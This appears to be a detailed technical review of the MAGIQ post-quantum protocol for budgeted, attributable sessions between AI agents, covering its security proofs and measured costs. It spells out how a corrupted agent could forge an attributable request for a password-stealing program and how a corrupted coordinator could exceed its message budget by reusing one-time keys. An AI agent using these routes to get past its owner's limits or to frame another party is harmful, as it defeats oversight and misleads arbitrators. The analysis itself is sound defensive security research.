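According to Avizeh and colleagues, task messages are "publicly verifiably attributable" to the agent that sent them and, through certificates, to its owner. F_Ases specifies much less, only outputting a corrupted agent's name if that agent sends an invalid message and the attacker orders an abort. In a session between two agents, the honest one can already work out who was at fault, and F_Ases gives it nothing that would convince an arbitrator.

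F_Ases also provides no attribution for valid messages, even harmful ones. MAGIQ's main example of accountability, a request for help with an attack program, can fit the format and the budget. In that case, the request need not cause an abort, and the innocent agent gets no record to defend itself with later.

Other work on accountability sets higher standards. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) extends UC to cover accountability, which it describes as the ability to obtain undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. In *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022) want everyone to be able to identify a malicious party. A name in one agent's output does not meet either standard.

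The protocol might provide such proof even though its specification doesn't require it, but it doesn't do so for ordinary task messages, because both agents have the session key. After a genuine session, Bob's agent could fabricate a request from Alice's agent as follows.

1. Take a genuine request that asks whether Tuesday at three is free.
2. Replace the text with a request for a program that steals passwords, and leave the chain values as they are.
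3. Compute a new tag with the session key k.

An arbitrator given the transcript and the key would find the tag and chain values correct. Even a secret seed would not prevent this fabrication, because the chain values do not depend on the message text. TLS doesn't help either, since its two ends also share their keys. Avizeh and colleagues describe its authentication as non-transferable, meaning it convinces the other end of the connection but nobody else.

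An arbitrator can still rely on some evidence about the session. Alice's agent signs its opening message with its own key, and an arbitrator who knows the session identifier can recompute the last link of the chain to confirm that the message was meant for Bob's agent. This shows that Alice's agent started a session with Bob's under certain budgets. If the seed were secret, the released chain values would also show the minimum number of messages Alice's agent had sent. Bob's agent signs nothing in the handshake, so the evidence about it is weaker, though Bob's signature shows that he authorized its chain.

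The accountability claim would therefore be defensible if it were limited to sessions. It might extend to the first request if the handshake carried one, since the agent's signature would then cover the request's text. But Avizeh and colleagues make the claim about task messages in general, and neither the functionality nor the printed protocol supports it for those.

F_Ases could be made to specify the stronger property by recording the sender of every message and letting any party check whether a given agent sent a given text in a given session. The protocol would not realize this version of F_Ases, because an environment could corrupt Bob's agent, have it fabricate the request and ask an honest arbitrator to check it. The arbitrator would accept the request in the real execution, but in the ideal execution F_Ases would return that Alice's agent never sent it.

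To realize this functionality, the agents would have to sign what they send. Signing every message with XMSS would use up one one-time key per message. Signing a hash of the whole conversation at the end would need only one key per agent, but a malicious agent could leave before signing. As a compromise, each agent could sign a running hash every few messages, so that if one leaves suddenly, only the last few messages are unattributed.

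## Sessions with many agents and the measured cost

If Alice wants to meet Bob, Carol and Dave together, her calendar agent needs three A-sessions, one with each of their agents. Every message requires another language model run, so Alice may care more about the total length of the sessions than the length of any one. MAGIQ's C-session lets her set a message budget and a time budget for the whole task. Her agent, as coordinator, divides both budgets among the responders, and each responder has to enforce its share without consulting the others.

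### Why one long chain fails

Suppose Alice allows 20 messages and signs the end of a single hash chain of length 20 that isn't tied to a particular responder. Her agent sends three messages to Bob's agent, releasing ρ₁₉, ρ₁₈ and ρ₁₇, then sends ρ₁₆ to Carol's agent. Carol's agent can hash ρ₁₆ four times and get the value Alice signed, but it can't tell whether Dave's agent has already received ρ₁₆. A corrupted coordinator could therefore release the whole chain to all three responders and send 60 messages. To prevent this, each responder would need a history of the values the others had seen, and sending that history would make communication grow with the number of requests. Avizeh and colleagues reject the single chain for both reasons.

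Designers of micropayments met the same problem in the 1990s. Rivest and Shamir, in *PayWord and MicroMint*, made each chain valid for only one vendor, so a customer had to sign a new commitment for every vendor. They conceded that this overhead could become noticeable for a customer who switches vendors rapidly. Jutla and Yung (2012), in *PayTree*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, so one signature covers any number of vendors. MAGIQ combines the two ideas by putting separate chains under one signed tree.

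### Four chains of five

A Merkle tree condenses a list of values into a single value, the root, by hashing the values in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one remains. The protocol works as follows for 20 messages in four chains of five.

1. Alice's agent plans the task. It expects Bob to be difficult, so it assigns two chains to his agent and one each to Carol's and Dave's.
2. It builds the chains, with the responder's name and the session identifier in every link, and sends their end values E₁, E₂, E₃ and E₄ to Alice's software.
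3. The software computes N₁₂ = H(E₁, E₂), N₃₄ = H(E₃, E₄) and the root R = H(N₁₂, N₃₄). It signs R together with the chain length, 5.
4. To open the session with Carol's agent, Alice's agent sends R, the signature, E₃ and the chain value before E₃. It adds a Merkle proof, which consists of E₄ and N₁₂.
5. Carol's agent hashes E₃ with E₄, hashes N₁₂ with the result, and checks that this gives R. It also checks Alice's signature and the last link of the chain, then counts down from 5.

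Carol's agent can do all this alone. USENIX's *PayTree*, a summary of a talk by Jutla, reports that someone in the audience objected that the tree's flexibility uses bandwidth and storage, and that Jutla agreed. In MAGIQ the proof is small, at two hashes (64 bytes) for four chains and ten hashes for 1,024 chains.

Each chain works with only one responder in one session, so even a corrupted coordinator can send honest responders at most 4 × 5 = 20 messages. This limit holds only if Alice's software counts the chains and doesn't sign a second tree for the same task. Her signature covers the chain length of 5 but not the number of chains, so the responders can't tell how many chains the tree has.

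The division is rigid because Dave's agent cannot use the values left in Bob's chains. Opening a chain also uses one of its values. If the opening carries no request, four chains of five values leave room for 16 requests, while ten chains of two would leave room for only 10.

Alice could get the same protection by signing the four chain ends separately. With the tree she makes three fewer signatures, which saves her software less than 5 milliseconds at the speeds Avizeh and colleagues measured. She also uses three fewer one-time XMSS keys, which may matter more because the supply is limited.

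As in a single A-session, the time budget is unsigned, and only the coordinator checks the total. If Alice allows ten minutes in total, a corrupted coordinator could hold three five-minute sessions one after another.

### Plans that change along the way

The tree above requires a fixed plan, which Avizeh and colleagues call a static workflow. The coordinator must have the full list of responders before it sends the first message. But Bob's agent may reply that his manager, Erin, has to attend, and the signed tree contains no chain for Erin's agent. Alice's software could sign a new tree each time the plan changes, but that would require many extra exchanges with the coordinator.

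For such dynamic plans, MAGIQ uses another set of one-time signature keys. Alice's software generates four key pairs, builds the Merkle tree over the public keys instead of the chain ends, signs the root, and gives the private keys to the coordinator. When the coordinator learns about Erin, it builds a chain of five for her agent and signs the end with an unused key. Erin's agent checks this signature, the proof that the key is in Alice's tree, Alice's signature on the root, and the last link.

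As printed, this scheme doesn't enforce the total against a corrupted coordinator, which could proceed as follows.

1. Take one of the four private keys and build a separate chain of five for each of 100 responders.
2. Sign all 100 chain ends with that key.
3. Open a session with each responder, using the same Merkle proof every time.

Every check passes, and the coordinator can use 500 chain values on a budget of 20. Avizeh and colleagues assume "secure state management" to prevent key reuse, but their attacker obtains a corrupted agent's secret keys and internal state. The fixed plan avoids this problem because each place in its tree already belongs to a particular chain.

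Alice's trusted software could keep the private keys and sign one chain end with each. Every new chain would then require an exchange again, although this adds little overhead when the software and the agent share a device. Alternatively, responders could check for key reuse afterwards, since two different chain ends signed with the same key would show that the coordinator had cheated. But unlike a payment scheme, MAGIQ has no central broker to make this comparison.

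### Building the functionality from A-sessions

The C-session functionality, F_Cses, takes the task and the owners' limits and runs the coordinator's code to get a schedule of responders. Before the first request to each responder, it checks that the pair has permission and that the session's time limit falls within the total. It keeps one counter for the whole task and one for each responder. Like F_Ases, it leaks message lengths and similar details round by round.

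The C-session protocol obtains permission for each pair and then calls one instance of F_Ases per responder. Avizeh and colleagues argue that this protocol realizes F_Cses if the A-session protocol realizes F_Ases. The composition theorem would then let real A-sessions replace the ideal ones.

However, the A-sessions inside a C-session differ slightly from those in the A-session proof. In that proof, the responder checks an owner's signature on a single chain end, whereas in a C-session it checks a Merkle proof against a root that all the sessions share. This variant needs its own proof, and the shared signature needs a joint-state argument like Canetti and Rabin's.

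F_Ases also has no input for a total budget. Once it replaces the real sessions, the Merkle tree disappears from the protocol and nothing stops a corrupted coordinator from exceeding 20 messages. The environment can't use this to tell the executions apart, because F_Cses lets the attacker replace a corrupted coordinator's policy, including the total. The missing limit therefore doesn't break the proof, but Alice has no guarantee of her total when the coordinator is corrupted, which is the case the tree is meant to handle. A small budget functionality could provide that guarantee by allocating a share to each A-session and never allocating more than the total.

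The counters in F_Cses have the same off-by-one error as those in F_Ases. If they start at zero, a responder with a limit of 5 accepts a sixth request.

### Which corruptions the proof covers

The printed proof treats three cases.

- All agents are honest.
- Only the coordinator is corrupted.
- All the responders are corrupted and the coordinator is honest.

With one coordinator and three responders, 15 combinations of honest and corrupt agents include at least one honest agent, and these cases cover three of them. The theorem is meant to hold for all 15, since the attacker may corrupt any number of agents.

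One missing case is a single corrupted responder among honest ones. If the attacker controls Bob's agent, it sees the requests to that agent and can influence the rest of the task through its answers. The proof would have to show that the coordinator's messages to Carol's agent still stay confidential. The paper's argument for corrupted responders doesn't show this, because its simulator receives the whole task, including Carol's part.

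The coordinator might also collude with Bob's agent. The two can then exchange unlimited messages, so a limit of 20 can apply only to messages that reach Carol's and Dave's agents. F_Cses would have to state this weaker limit. In the talk that USENIX summarized, Jutla likewise treated honest merchants and merchants with arbitrary behaviour as separate scenarios. The missing cases may well be provable by simulating each session separately, but somebody has to check that this still works when sessions share a budget and information flows between them.

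The analysis covers only one hop, so Bob's agent could consult 50 other agents to answer one request, and Alice's budget would fall by only one. For dynamic plans, Avizeh and colleagues give a functionality and say their analysis extends to it, but they leave the complete proof to a full version of the paper. A proof guaranteeing Alice a fixed total would have to deal with the reuse of one-time keys.

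### What the prototype costs

Avizeh and colleagues tested MAGIQ on a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory, with each owner's software and agents sharing one device, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared MAGIQ with SAGA, which Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) had reported to add minimal overhead. According to *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), a SAGA token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, after which the agent must contact the Provider again. A token for ten requests therefore corresponds roughly to an A-session of ten requests.

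The tests measure computing time, data volume and delay when the system runs normally. They include no attacks, so they are not evidence of security; a version of MAGIQ that skipped a signature check would have scored slightly better.

| Cost | MAGIQ | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an owner (owner's side) | 36.2 s | 2.3 ms |
| Registering an agent (owner's side) | 36.0 s | 15.1 ms |
| Computation to set up a session (all parties) | 17.33 ms | 6.46 ms |
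| Computation per request (both agents) | 0.06 ms | 1.70 ms |
| Data to set up a session | 88.65 KB | 2.12 KB |
| Data per request | 0.56 KB | 0.59 KB |
| Added delay with two agents | 0.176 s | 0.165 s |

Registration takes about 36 seconds because XMSS generates all its one-time keys in advance, 65,536 in the variant tested. After that, each recurring operation takes less than 5 milliseconds. MAGIQ needs more computation than SAGA to set up a session but less for each request, so by these figures it uses less in total once a session reaches seven requests. The two prototypes use different cryptographic libraries, however, so some of the difference may come from the software rather than the protocols.

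Avizeh and colleagues calculated the delay of 0.176 seconds rather than measuring it in a trial across continents. They added the measured computing time to published network delays, with the initiator in Europe, the responder in Asia and the Provider on the US west coast. They put the computing time at 20.33 milliseconds per session, although the individual times they list add up to 17.33. With either figure, nearly all the delay is the round trip to the Provider, which SAGA also requires.

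Avizeh and colleagues also ran three tasks from the SAGA tests, which involved a calendar, email and writing. Newer language models such as GPT-5.4 took between 7 and 31 seconds per task. They put MAGIQ's share of total execution time at well under 2%, but their figures give about 2.1% for the fastest runs.

With one coordinator and two responders working through a fixed plan in sequence, the added delay was 0.336 seconds, slightly less than twice the delay for two agents. The models took 10 to 67 seconds, but the 10-second figure, for GPT-5.4-mini on the writing task, is identical to the two-agent figure and may be a copying error. The next fastest run took 23 seconds, and the delay is about 1.4% of that. None of the experiments gives a separate time for building or checking the Merkle tree, though a few extra hashes should take very little time.

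The clearest drawback of protection against quantum computers is the extra bandwidth. Setting up a session takes about 42 times as much data as in SAGA, mostly for certificates and signatures. Over a session of ten requests, the ratio falls to about 12. A coordinator with 15 responders would need about 1.3 MB for set-up, which is minor for a workstation but could matter on a slow mobile connection. SAGA's messages are smaller because it uses elliptic curves, which NIST's draft plan would phase out. NIST finalized that plan in October 2026, according to *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* (2026).

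A Provider could be limited more by its supply of one-time keys than by its speed. Avizeh and colleagues consider a Provider serving 100 agents that each open a new session every minute. Computing the 144,000 permissions this requires each day takes only about seven minutes. But each permission needs a signature, and if the Provider uses the same XMSS variant as the agents, it will run out of keys in about 11 hours. If it then replaced its public key, every owner would have to sign their agent details again, because those details include the key. The performance tests don't cover key replacement. Longer sessions or an XMSS variant with more keys would ease the problem.

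## Simulators and hybrid games

A UC proof constructs a simulator and then shows that no environment can tell the simulated execution from the real one. Cryptographers usually show this by turning one execution into the other in small steps, called hybrid games. Avizeh and colleagues give simulators for all four MAGIQ protocols but leave the hybrid games to a full version of their paper, which does not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

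The missing steps are hybrid games, intermediate experiments like those in the proof of the composition theorem. They are unrelated to the hybrid model, in which a protocol calls ideal functionalities. A proof in that model may use many hybrid games or none.

### How a sequence of games works

Game 0 is the real execution and the last game is the ideal one. By the triangle inequality, the environment's advantage between these two is at most the sum of its advantages between neighbouring games, as in the proof of the composition theorem, which replaced sessions one at a time. If each game changes only one thing, each advantage in the sum is fairly easy to bound. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, sorts the changes into three types.

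A bridging step rewrites a game without changing any probability. For example, a game can choose all of a random oracle's answers at the start, or choose each answer when somebody first asks for it, and nobody could tell the difference. Bridging steps add nothing to the bound on the distinguishing advantage, and mostly prepare for other steps.

A step based on indistinguishability replaces one ingredient with another that no efficient program can distinguish from the original. Shoup illustrates this with ElGamal encryption. The recipient publishes g^x for a secret x. The sender picks a random y and sends g^y along with the message multiplied by g^(xy). In Game 0, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. In Game 1, the sender multiplies the message by g^z instead, for a random z. The product is then random whatever the message was, so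 the attacker guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2.

To compare the two games, Shoup builds a program that receives g^x, g^y and a third value, runs the game with them, and outputs 1 if the attacker guesses correctly. The program runs Game 0 if the third value is g^(xy) and Game 1 if it is g^z. An attacker who did noticeably better in Game 0 would therefore let this program distinguish g^(xy) from g^z, which is assumed to be hard.

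The remaining type relies on a failure event F. If two games run identically unless F happens, their probabilities differ by at most Pr[F], since the runs without F contribute equally to both. Shoup calls this the Difference Lemma and admits that it is trivial. The proof for the refund protocol used it once, with a forged signature as F. The bound on Pr[F] can come from a cryptographic assumption or from simple counting. If Pr[F] is hard to bound in both games, it can be bounded in a later game where this is easier.

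UC papers commonly use the term "hybrid argument" for sequences of games that include failure events, though Shoup considers this a stretch. Bellare and Rogaway write games more formally, as programs that set a flag when a failure occurs. Using this method, *Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs and the Security of Triple Encryption* (2006) settled an old question about the security of encrypting three times with the DES cipher, whose keys have only 56 bits. In an idealized model of the cipher, the attacker's advantage stays small until the attacker has made about 2^78 queries.

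### A published proof in five games

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two servers run a neural network on private data. Each server has a small trusted hardware module, but the rest of one server, including its operating system and graphics processor, may be malicious. The system splits every secret value between the servers and attaches three authentication tags, made with keys that stay inside the modules. To check a value, the modules first fix the bytes that the servers submitted and only then draw random challenges.

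| Game | Change from the previous game | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | None (the real execution) | |
| H1 | Key set-up and encrypted channels become ideal | ε_setup + ε_channel |
| H2 | Pseudorandom values become random, and the run stops if the attacker breaks a hash or certificate that ties data together | ε_prf + ε_bind |
| H3 | The run stops if the modules accept a wrong value | Q(2/p)³ |
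| H4 | The ideal functionality and the simulator take over | ε_trace |

The last term, ε_trace, covers what the malicious host can observe from outside a module, such as timing and power use. The simulator has to imitate this too.

The step to H3 uses a counting argument to bound the probability of a failure event, in which a server changes a value and still passes all three checks. The tags are numbers modulo the prime p = 2^61 − 1. The server can pass the check on one tag only by guessing a secret key or getting a lucky random challenge. Each has a probability of about 1/p, so the total is less than 2/p, or about 2^(−60). The bound is therefore about 2^(−180) for passing all three checks, and about 2^(−148) over Q = 2^32 batches of checks.

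Xue and colleagues also used this calculation to choose the number of tags. The bound would be 2^(−28) with one tag and 2^(−88) with two. They chose three, the smallest number that brings the bound below 2^(−128), the security level of their other components. According to their performance model, the third tag increases the time for one query to a small language model from 3.18 to 3.83 seconds.

The games have to come in this order because the calculation for H3 requires keys that are truly random and hidden from the attacker. The real system derives its keys from a pseudorandom function, which H2 removes.

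Apart from the counting term, the bound consists of assumptions without numerical values. Xue and colleagues also claim only stand-alone security, for executions run one after another. Using hybrid games does not by itself make a proof composable. For composability, they would need a simulator that works while the environment takes part throughout the execution.

### Programming and observing the random oracle

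MAGIQ's proof is meant to provide a simulator of this kind. When Alice's agent is corrupted and Bob's is honest, the simulator in Avizeh and colleagues works roughly as follows.

1. When Alice's agent opens a session, check its signatures and pass its stated budgets to F_Ases.
2. Take the hash of the task from the session identifier, ask the random oracle which task it came from, and submit that task to F_Ases on behalf of Alice's agent.
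3. For each later request, check the tag and set the random oracle so that the new chain value hashes to the previous one.
4. Run the code of Bob's agent on the request, and send back the response with a tag and the next value of Bob's chain.

Steps 2 and 3 use two special operations of MAGIQ's global random oracle, programming and observation. Programming sets the answer to a query, but fails if the oracle has already answered that query. Observation returns a list of certain queries made from outside the session. There are problems with how the printed simulator uses both operations.

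If we read step 3's shorthand for the chain value as the full hash input, the step gives the wrong result in both cases that matter.

| Value released by Alice's agent | Bob's real agent | Printed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The next value of a properly built chain | Accepts it | Aborts, because the oracle answered this query when Alice's agent built the chain |
| A random string | Rejects it | Programs the oracle to make the link valid, and accepts it |

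An environment can tell the real session from the simulated one just by making the corrupted agent follow the protocol, because the real session then continues while the simulated one stops at the first request. To fix this, the simulator should query the oracle on the released value and compare the answer with the previous value, as Bob's real agent does. This doesn't require programming the oracle.

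The difficulty in step 2 is worse when Alice's agent is honest and Bob's is corrupted. The printed simulator then tries to recover Alice's real task in the same way to work out what her agent would say.

The simulator generally can't list the oracle query that hashed the task. Every query to the oracle carries a session label, and the simulator can list only those queries that carry its own session's label but came from outside that session. The session identifier contains the hash of the task, so someone must have hashed the task before the identifier existed, under some other label.

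Redesigning the oracle would not help much either, because the real attacker can also use the observation command. If the simulator could use it to read an honest agent's task, a real attacker could run the same steps and read the task too. The simulator would then succeed only because the protocol had revealed what Alice wanted done.

A corrupted initiator causes a related problem because it may have no task. It can put a random string in the session identifier where the hash should be. Bob's real agent never learns the task, so it can't detect this, but the simulator has no task to submit to F_Ases, which cannot run without one. Both problems disappear if F_Ases accepts requests directly from a corrupted initiator and gives a corrupted responder the text of the requests addressed to it, because the simulator then doesn't need the task.

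The ideal channel reveals the length of every message to the attacker, who can pass it on to the environment. The simulator therefore has to produce these lengths even when both agents are honest, a case that Avizeh and colleagues call "straightforward" on the grounds that the environment sees only the agents' outputs. It can probably compute them from the lengths that F_Ases leaks by adding the fixed size of the tags and chain values, but the printed simulator does not include this step.

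### Running the same agent twice

In step 4, the simulator runs the code of Bob's agent to produce a response. F_Ases has already run the same code on the same request, but it sent the simulator only the length of the response and the budgets. Bob's agent is a language model with access to his calendar, so running it again may be less safe than rerunning an ordinary program with no secrets.

Suppose Bob has exactly one free day next week, which the environment picks at random from five. Alice's corrupted agent asks which day it is. Bob's real agent always answers correctly. A simulator that has the agent's code but not the calendar can only guess, and is right one time in five. If we give the simulator the calendar, it answers correctly, but the attacker in the ideal execution now has Bob's whole calendar. The theorem then no longer shows that a session keeps the rest of the calendar private.

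Randomness causes a separate problem. Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones, so two runs on the same input can differ. To see how this affects the proof, suppose that Alice's agent is honest, Bob's is corrupted, and the simulator somehow has the task. The environment proceeds as follows.

1. Give Alice's agent this task: choose Tuesday or Wednesday at random, propose it to Bob's agent, and report the day you proposed.
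2. Read the proposal that reaches Bob's corrupted agent.
3. Output 1 if it matches the day that Alice's agent reports, and 0 otherwise.

In the real execution, one agent makes one choice, so the days always match. In the ideal execution, the proposal comes from the simulator's run and the report from F_Ases's run. If the two runs choose independently, the days match only half the time. The environment therefore distinguishes the executions with advantage 1/2, though the proposal and the report each look normal on their own. With ten possible days, the advantage would be 9/10.

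Xue and colleagues address the same point in their proof, where some values, such as r and r + 1, come from a single random number. They show that a simulator may choose these values in a different order but not independently, because their joint distribution must be correct.

The two runs would agree if F_Ases shared its random choices with the simulator, but this would reveal too much. The choices that determine the next proposal may also determine later ones, or a secret limit that Alice's agent set for itself. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word would remove the deliberate randomness, but the proof would then apply only to agents that run this way and produce exactly the same text each time.

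A second run can also have side effects. Avizeh and colleagues let the responder consult other agents before it answers. If Bob's agent asks Carol's for a room, and F_Ases and the simulator each run the code of Bob's agent, Carol's agent may receive two requests, and an environment that controls Carol's agent can count them.

It is simpler to run each honest agent once, inside F_Ases. F_Ases gives the simulator the text of any message to a corrupted agent, which would read it anyway, but only the length of a message between honest agents. The simulator then needs no calendar, random choices or copy of the language model. The same is true if the models stay outside F_Ases and submit their messages as inputs.

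### A reconstructed sequence for a corrupted initiator

These repairs make it possible to sketch the games that the printed proof leaves out. The following sequence is a reconstruction for one A-session in which Alice's agent is corrupted and Bob's is honest. The proof in Avizeh and colleagues' full version may proceed differently.

The sequence of games can't end at F_Ases as printed, because several environments already distinguish it from the protocol. The reconstruction uses a corrected version that counts requests and responses separately, uses up a permission when a session begins, and lets the attacker lower Alice's message budget but not raise it. It also exchanges message texts with the corrupted agent as just described. On the protocol side, the Provider's token includes the initiator's name and key, the seeds of the hash chains are random, and Alice's software signs exactly one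 chain for each session she permits.

**Game 0** is the real execution over post-quantum TLS.

**Game 1** replaces each TLS connection with the ideal channel. If TLS realizes that channel with error ε_TLS and the session uses c connections, the composition theorem bounds the resulting difference by c·ε_TLS. Avizeh and colleagues' theorem assumes ideal channels, so their proof would start from this game.

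**Game 2** stops if Bob's agent accepts a signature that an honest party never made. Bob's agent relies on signatures from Alice, the Provider and the certificate authority. The earlier reduction for n signers applies with n = 3, so the difference is at most 3·ε_sig, where ε_sig bounds the chance of winning the unforgeability game (EUF-CMA).

In **Game 3**, the simulator takes over the cryptographic work of Bob's agent. It picks the random value r₂, computes the session key and the tags, and builds Bob's chain from a random seed. It uses the same algorithms as the real agent, so this bridging step adds nothing to the distinguishing advantage.

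In Game 3, Alice's corrupted agent knows the session key and can compute any tag, so the tags give no protection against it. Avizeh and colleagues list the unforgeability of HMAC among the reasons why their simulation works, but against this agent the proof has to rely on the signatures, the chains and the counting.

**Game 4** stops if either of two events occurs in the hash chains. In the first, one chain end signed by Alice passes the check in two different sessions. Each link includes the session identifier and the name of the other agent, so this requires two different inputs with the same hash. The corrupted agent builds the chain itself and can search for such a collision before it asks for Alice's signature. For a 256-bit hash modelled as a random oracle, q queries find a collision with probability at most about q²/2^257.

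In the second event, the attacker produces a value from Bob's chain that his agent has not yet released. This would falsify any evidence of how many messages Bob's agent had sent, but it would not disturb the session, because Bob's agent accepts only the value it released last. Each query tests one candidate for one position in the chain, so the probability is about q/2^256.

**Game 5** moves the permission, the counters and the clock check from Bob's agent into the corrected F_Ases. After the earlier games, every accepted budget is one that Alice signed for this session. The agent and the functionality therefore apply the same limits to the same messages, so this step adds nothing to the distinguishing advantage.

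| Step | Type | Bound | Value for q = 2^64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1: ideal channels | Indistinguishability | c·ε_TLS | Depends on TLS |
| 1 to 2: no forged signatures | Failure event | 3·ε_sig | Depends on the signature scheme |
| 2 to 3: simulated keys and tags | Bridging | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4: no reused or guessed chain values | Failure event | q²/2^257 + q/2^256 | 2^(−129) + 2^(−192) |
| 4 to 5: ideal budget checks | Bridging | 0 | 0 |

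The environment's total advantage is therefore at most

c·ε_TLS + 3·ε_sig + q²/2^257 + q/2^256.

For 2^64 hash queries, the last two terms add up to roughly 2^(−129). MAGIQ's overall security level also depends on the first two terms, which the proof leaves as assumptions.

Bridging steps, which add nothing to the bound, need the closest reading because they must hold exactly. If an assumption turns out to be weaker than expected, the bound gets worse but the sequence of games still holds. With the single counter in the printed F_Ases, however, the difference between Games 4 and 5 would be 1, and no cryptographic assumption could reduce it. Writing out the games would probably have revealed the counting errors in the functionalities, since each counter has to appear on both sides of a step.

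The simulator in this sequence never programs or observes the random oracle. Only the analysis of Game 4 uses the attacker's queries, to calculate a probability. The simulator must use the same global oracle as everyone else, but a calculation about the whole experiment can use any information in it.

### Attackers who query in superposition

MAGIQ is meant to resist an attacker with a quantum computer, which can run a computation on a superposition of many inputs at once. Honest parties in MAGIQ exchange only ordinary messages, so the attacker can't send Bob's agent a superposition of requests. But SHA-256 is public, so the attacker can evaluate it in superposition on their own computer. For this reason, Boneh and colleagues argued in 2011 that a random oracle should accept queries in superposition if the attacker is quantum, and they gave an example of a protocol that is secure only against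 attackers who query one input at a time.

The oracle used by Avizeh and colleagues accepts only classical bit strings. Read literally, their theorem covers an attacker who can use a quantum computer against everything except the hash function, the component MAGIQ uses most. The oracle's special powers are also hard to carry over.

To observe an attacker's queries, a simulator must keep a list of them. Writing down a query that is in superposition amounts to measuring it, which can disturb the attacker's computation in a way the attacker notices. Zhandry showed in 2019 how to avoid this by keeping the record itself in superposition. A proof can then use the record to bound the probability of a collision, for example. A simulator that reads a query from the record mid-session and acts on it is harder to justify, because the proof must show that the reading disturbs the attacker very little.

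Programming the oracle has a similar problem. MAGIQ's oracle does not program a query it has already answered, but a single quantum query can cover every possible input, making it unclear which inputs still count as unanswered. Programming often still works in a proof when the input contains a long, fresh random value, though the bound is somewhat weaker. The printed simulator instead programs inputs the attacker has chosen.

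The reconstructed simulator avoids these difficulties because it uses neither power. Its reductions also run the attacker only once, without rewinding, so they apply to quantum attackers as long as TLS and the signature scheme resist them. In 2010, Unruh proved a general theorem that a classical UC proof remains valid against quantum attackers if it holds for attackers with unlimited computing power. The theorem does not apply to MAGIQ, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge signatures.

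What changes in the reconstruction is the bound for the hash chains. Quantum computers search faster, and the following values leave out constant factors.

| Event in Game 4 | Classical attacker, 2^64 queries | Quantum attacker, 2^64 queries |
|---|---|---|
| One signed chain end fits two sessions | q²/2^257 = 2^(−129) | q³/2^256 = 2^(−64) |
| The attacker guesses an unreleased value | q/2^256 = 2^(−192) | q²/2^256 = 2^(−128) |

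A chance of 2^(−64) is still tiny, and 2^64 hash computations are far beyond any quantum computer built so far. But the margin is much smaller than "256-bit" suggests, and it would fall short of the 2^(−128) target set by Xue and colleagues. Applying the composition theorem to a million sessions would weaken the bound further, to about 2^(−44). A direct analysis of all the sessions together would avoid this loss, because the attacker's 2^64 queries must cover all of them.

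A small change to the protocol would remove the larger term. Alice's software could sign the session identifier and the name of Bob's agent along with the chain end and its length. The software needs to know the identifier and the name anyway to enforce Alice's policy. A collision would then no longer let the agent reuse the signature elsewhere, and the bound for the chains would improve to about 2^(−128).

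The signature term needs its own quantum analysis. An attacker can evaluate the hash function in superposition on its own machine and also ask an honest signer to sign messages, which makes the signer hash an input that the attacker has partly chosen. *Hybrid-Query Bounds with Partial Input Control* (Huelsing, Kudinov and Majenz, 2025) gives a method for bounding what an attacker can achieve with this mixture of quantum and classical queries. It applies the method to the M-eTCR property, which concerns finding a second message that matches one of many signed hashes. Hash-based signatures such as XMSS depend on this property when they compress a message before signing it, so such bounds would help quantify ε_sig for MAGIQ.

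## Static, adaptive and mobile corruption

In the MAGIQ proof, Avizheh and colleagues let the attacker corrupt agents only before the protocol starts, so every simulator has the list of corrupted agents from the beginning. But an agent may work for months, and someone who steals its keys will probably do so while it is running. Some protocols that are secure against an attacker who must choose its victims in advance fail completely against one who can choose them during the run.

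### Corruption models

A corruption model specifies when the attacker chooses its victims and what power it gains over them.

| Timing | When the attacker chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Before the execution | Alice installs an agent that already contains the attacker's code |
| Adaptive | At any time, using what it has seen so far | The attacker watches the network, finds the busiest agent and breaks into it |
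| Mobile | At any time, and it can also lose control again | The attacker holds Alice's agent until she reinstalls it, then moves on to Bob's |

A passive (honest-but-curious) attacker reads a party's memory while the party keeps following the protocol. An active attacker also decides what the party sends. Either kind of corruption can be static, adaptive or mobile. In MAGIQ, agent corruption is static and active.

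Adaptive corruption is stronger when honest parties cannot reliably erase data. The attacker then finds every message the corrupted party has received and every random choice it has made, whereas with secure erasure the attacker finds only what the protocol required the party to keep. In the framework of Hofheinz and Shoup, the protocol's program determines which case applies by specifying what a machine stores. Corruption in that framework is adaptive by default, and modeling a static attacker requires adding a shared functionality.

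Hofheinz and Shoup also treat a machine as corrupt once any of its subroutines is corrupt, since an attacker who controls only the program for secure connections can impersonate the machine. By this rule, an agent with a compromised TLS library is corrupt even if its language model works correctly.

Mobile corruption matters most for secrets that several machines hold jointly. Suppose Alice's company splits a key among 50 agents so that nobody can rebuild it without all 50 shares, and an attacker can control ten agents at a time. If the attacker moves each week to ten agents it has not yet controlled, it has the key after five weeks. In a proactive protocol, the agents replace their shares each week with new shares of the same key, and shares from different weeks cannot be combined to rebuild it.

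### The commitment problem

Under static corruption, the simulator can easily fake encrypted traffic. If Bob's agent is corrupted, the functionality gives the simulator the messages addressed to that agent, and the simulator encrypts the real text. If Bob's agent is honest, it will stay honest, so nobody will ever see its private key and the simulator can encrypt zeros instead.

An adaptive attacker removes this certainty. Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) explain in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* that an ordinary ciphertext commits its sender to the plaintext. The following environment exploits this commitment.

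1. Make Alice's agent send Bob's agent one encrypted bit b, chosen at random, where 1 accepts a meeting and 0 declines it.
2. Record the ciphertext from the network.
3. Corrupt Bob's agent, take its private key and decrypt the ciphertext.
4. Output 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

In the real execution, the environment always outputs 1. In the ideal execution, the simulator must produce a ciphertext before it receives b. The functionality reveals b when the environment corrupts Bob's agent, but by then the ciphertext can decrypt to only one value, which is wrong half the time. The environment therefore has an advantage of 1/2.

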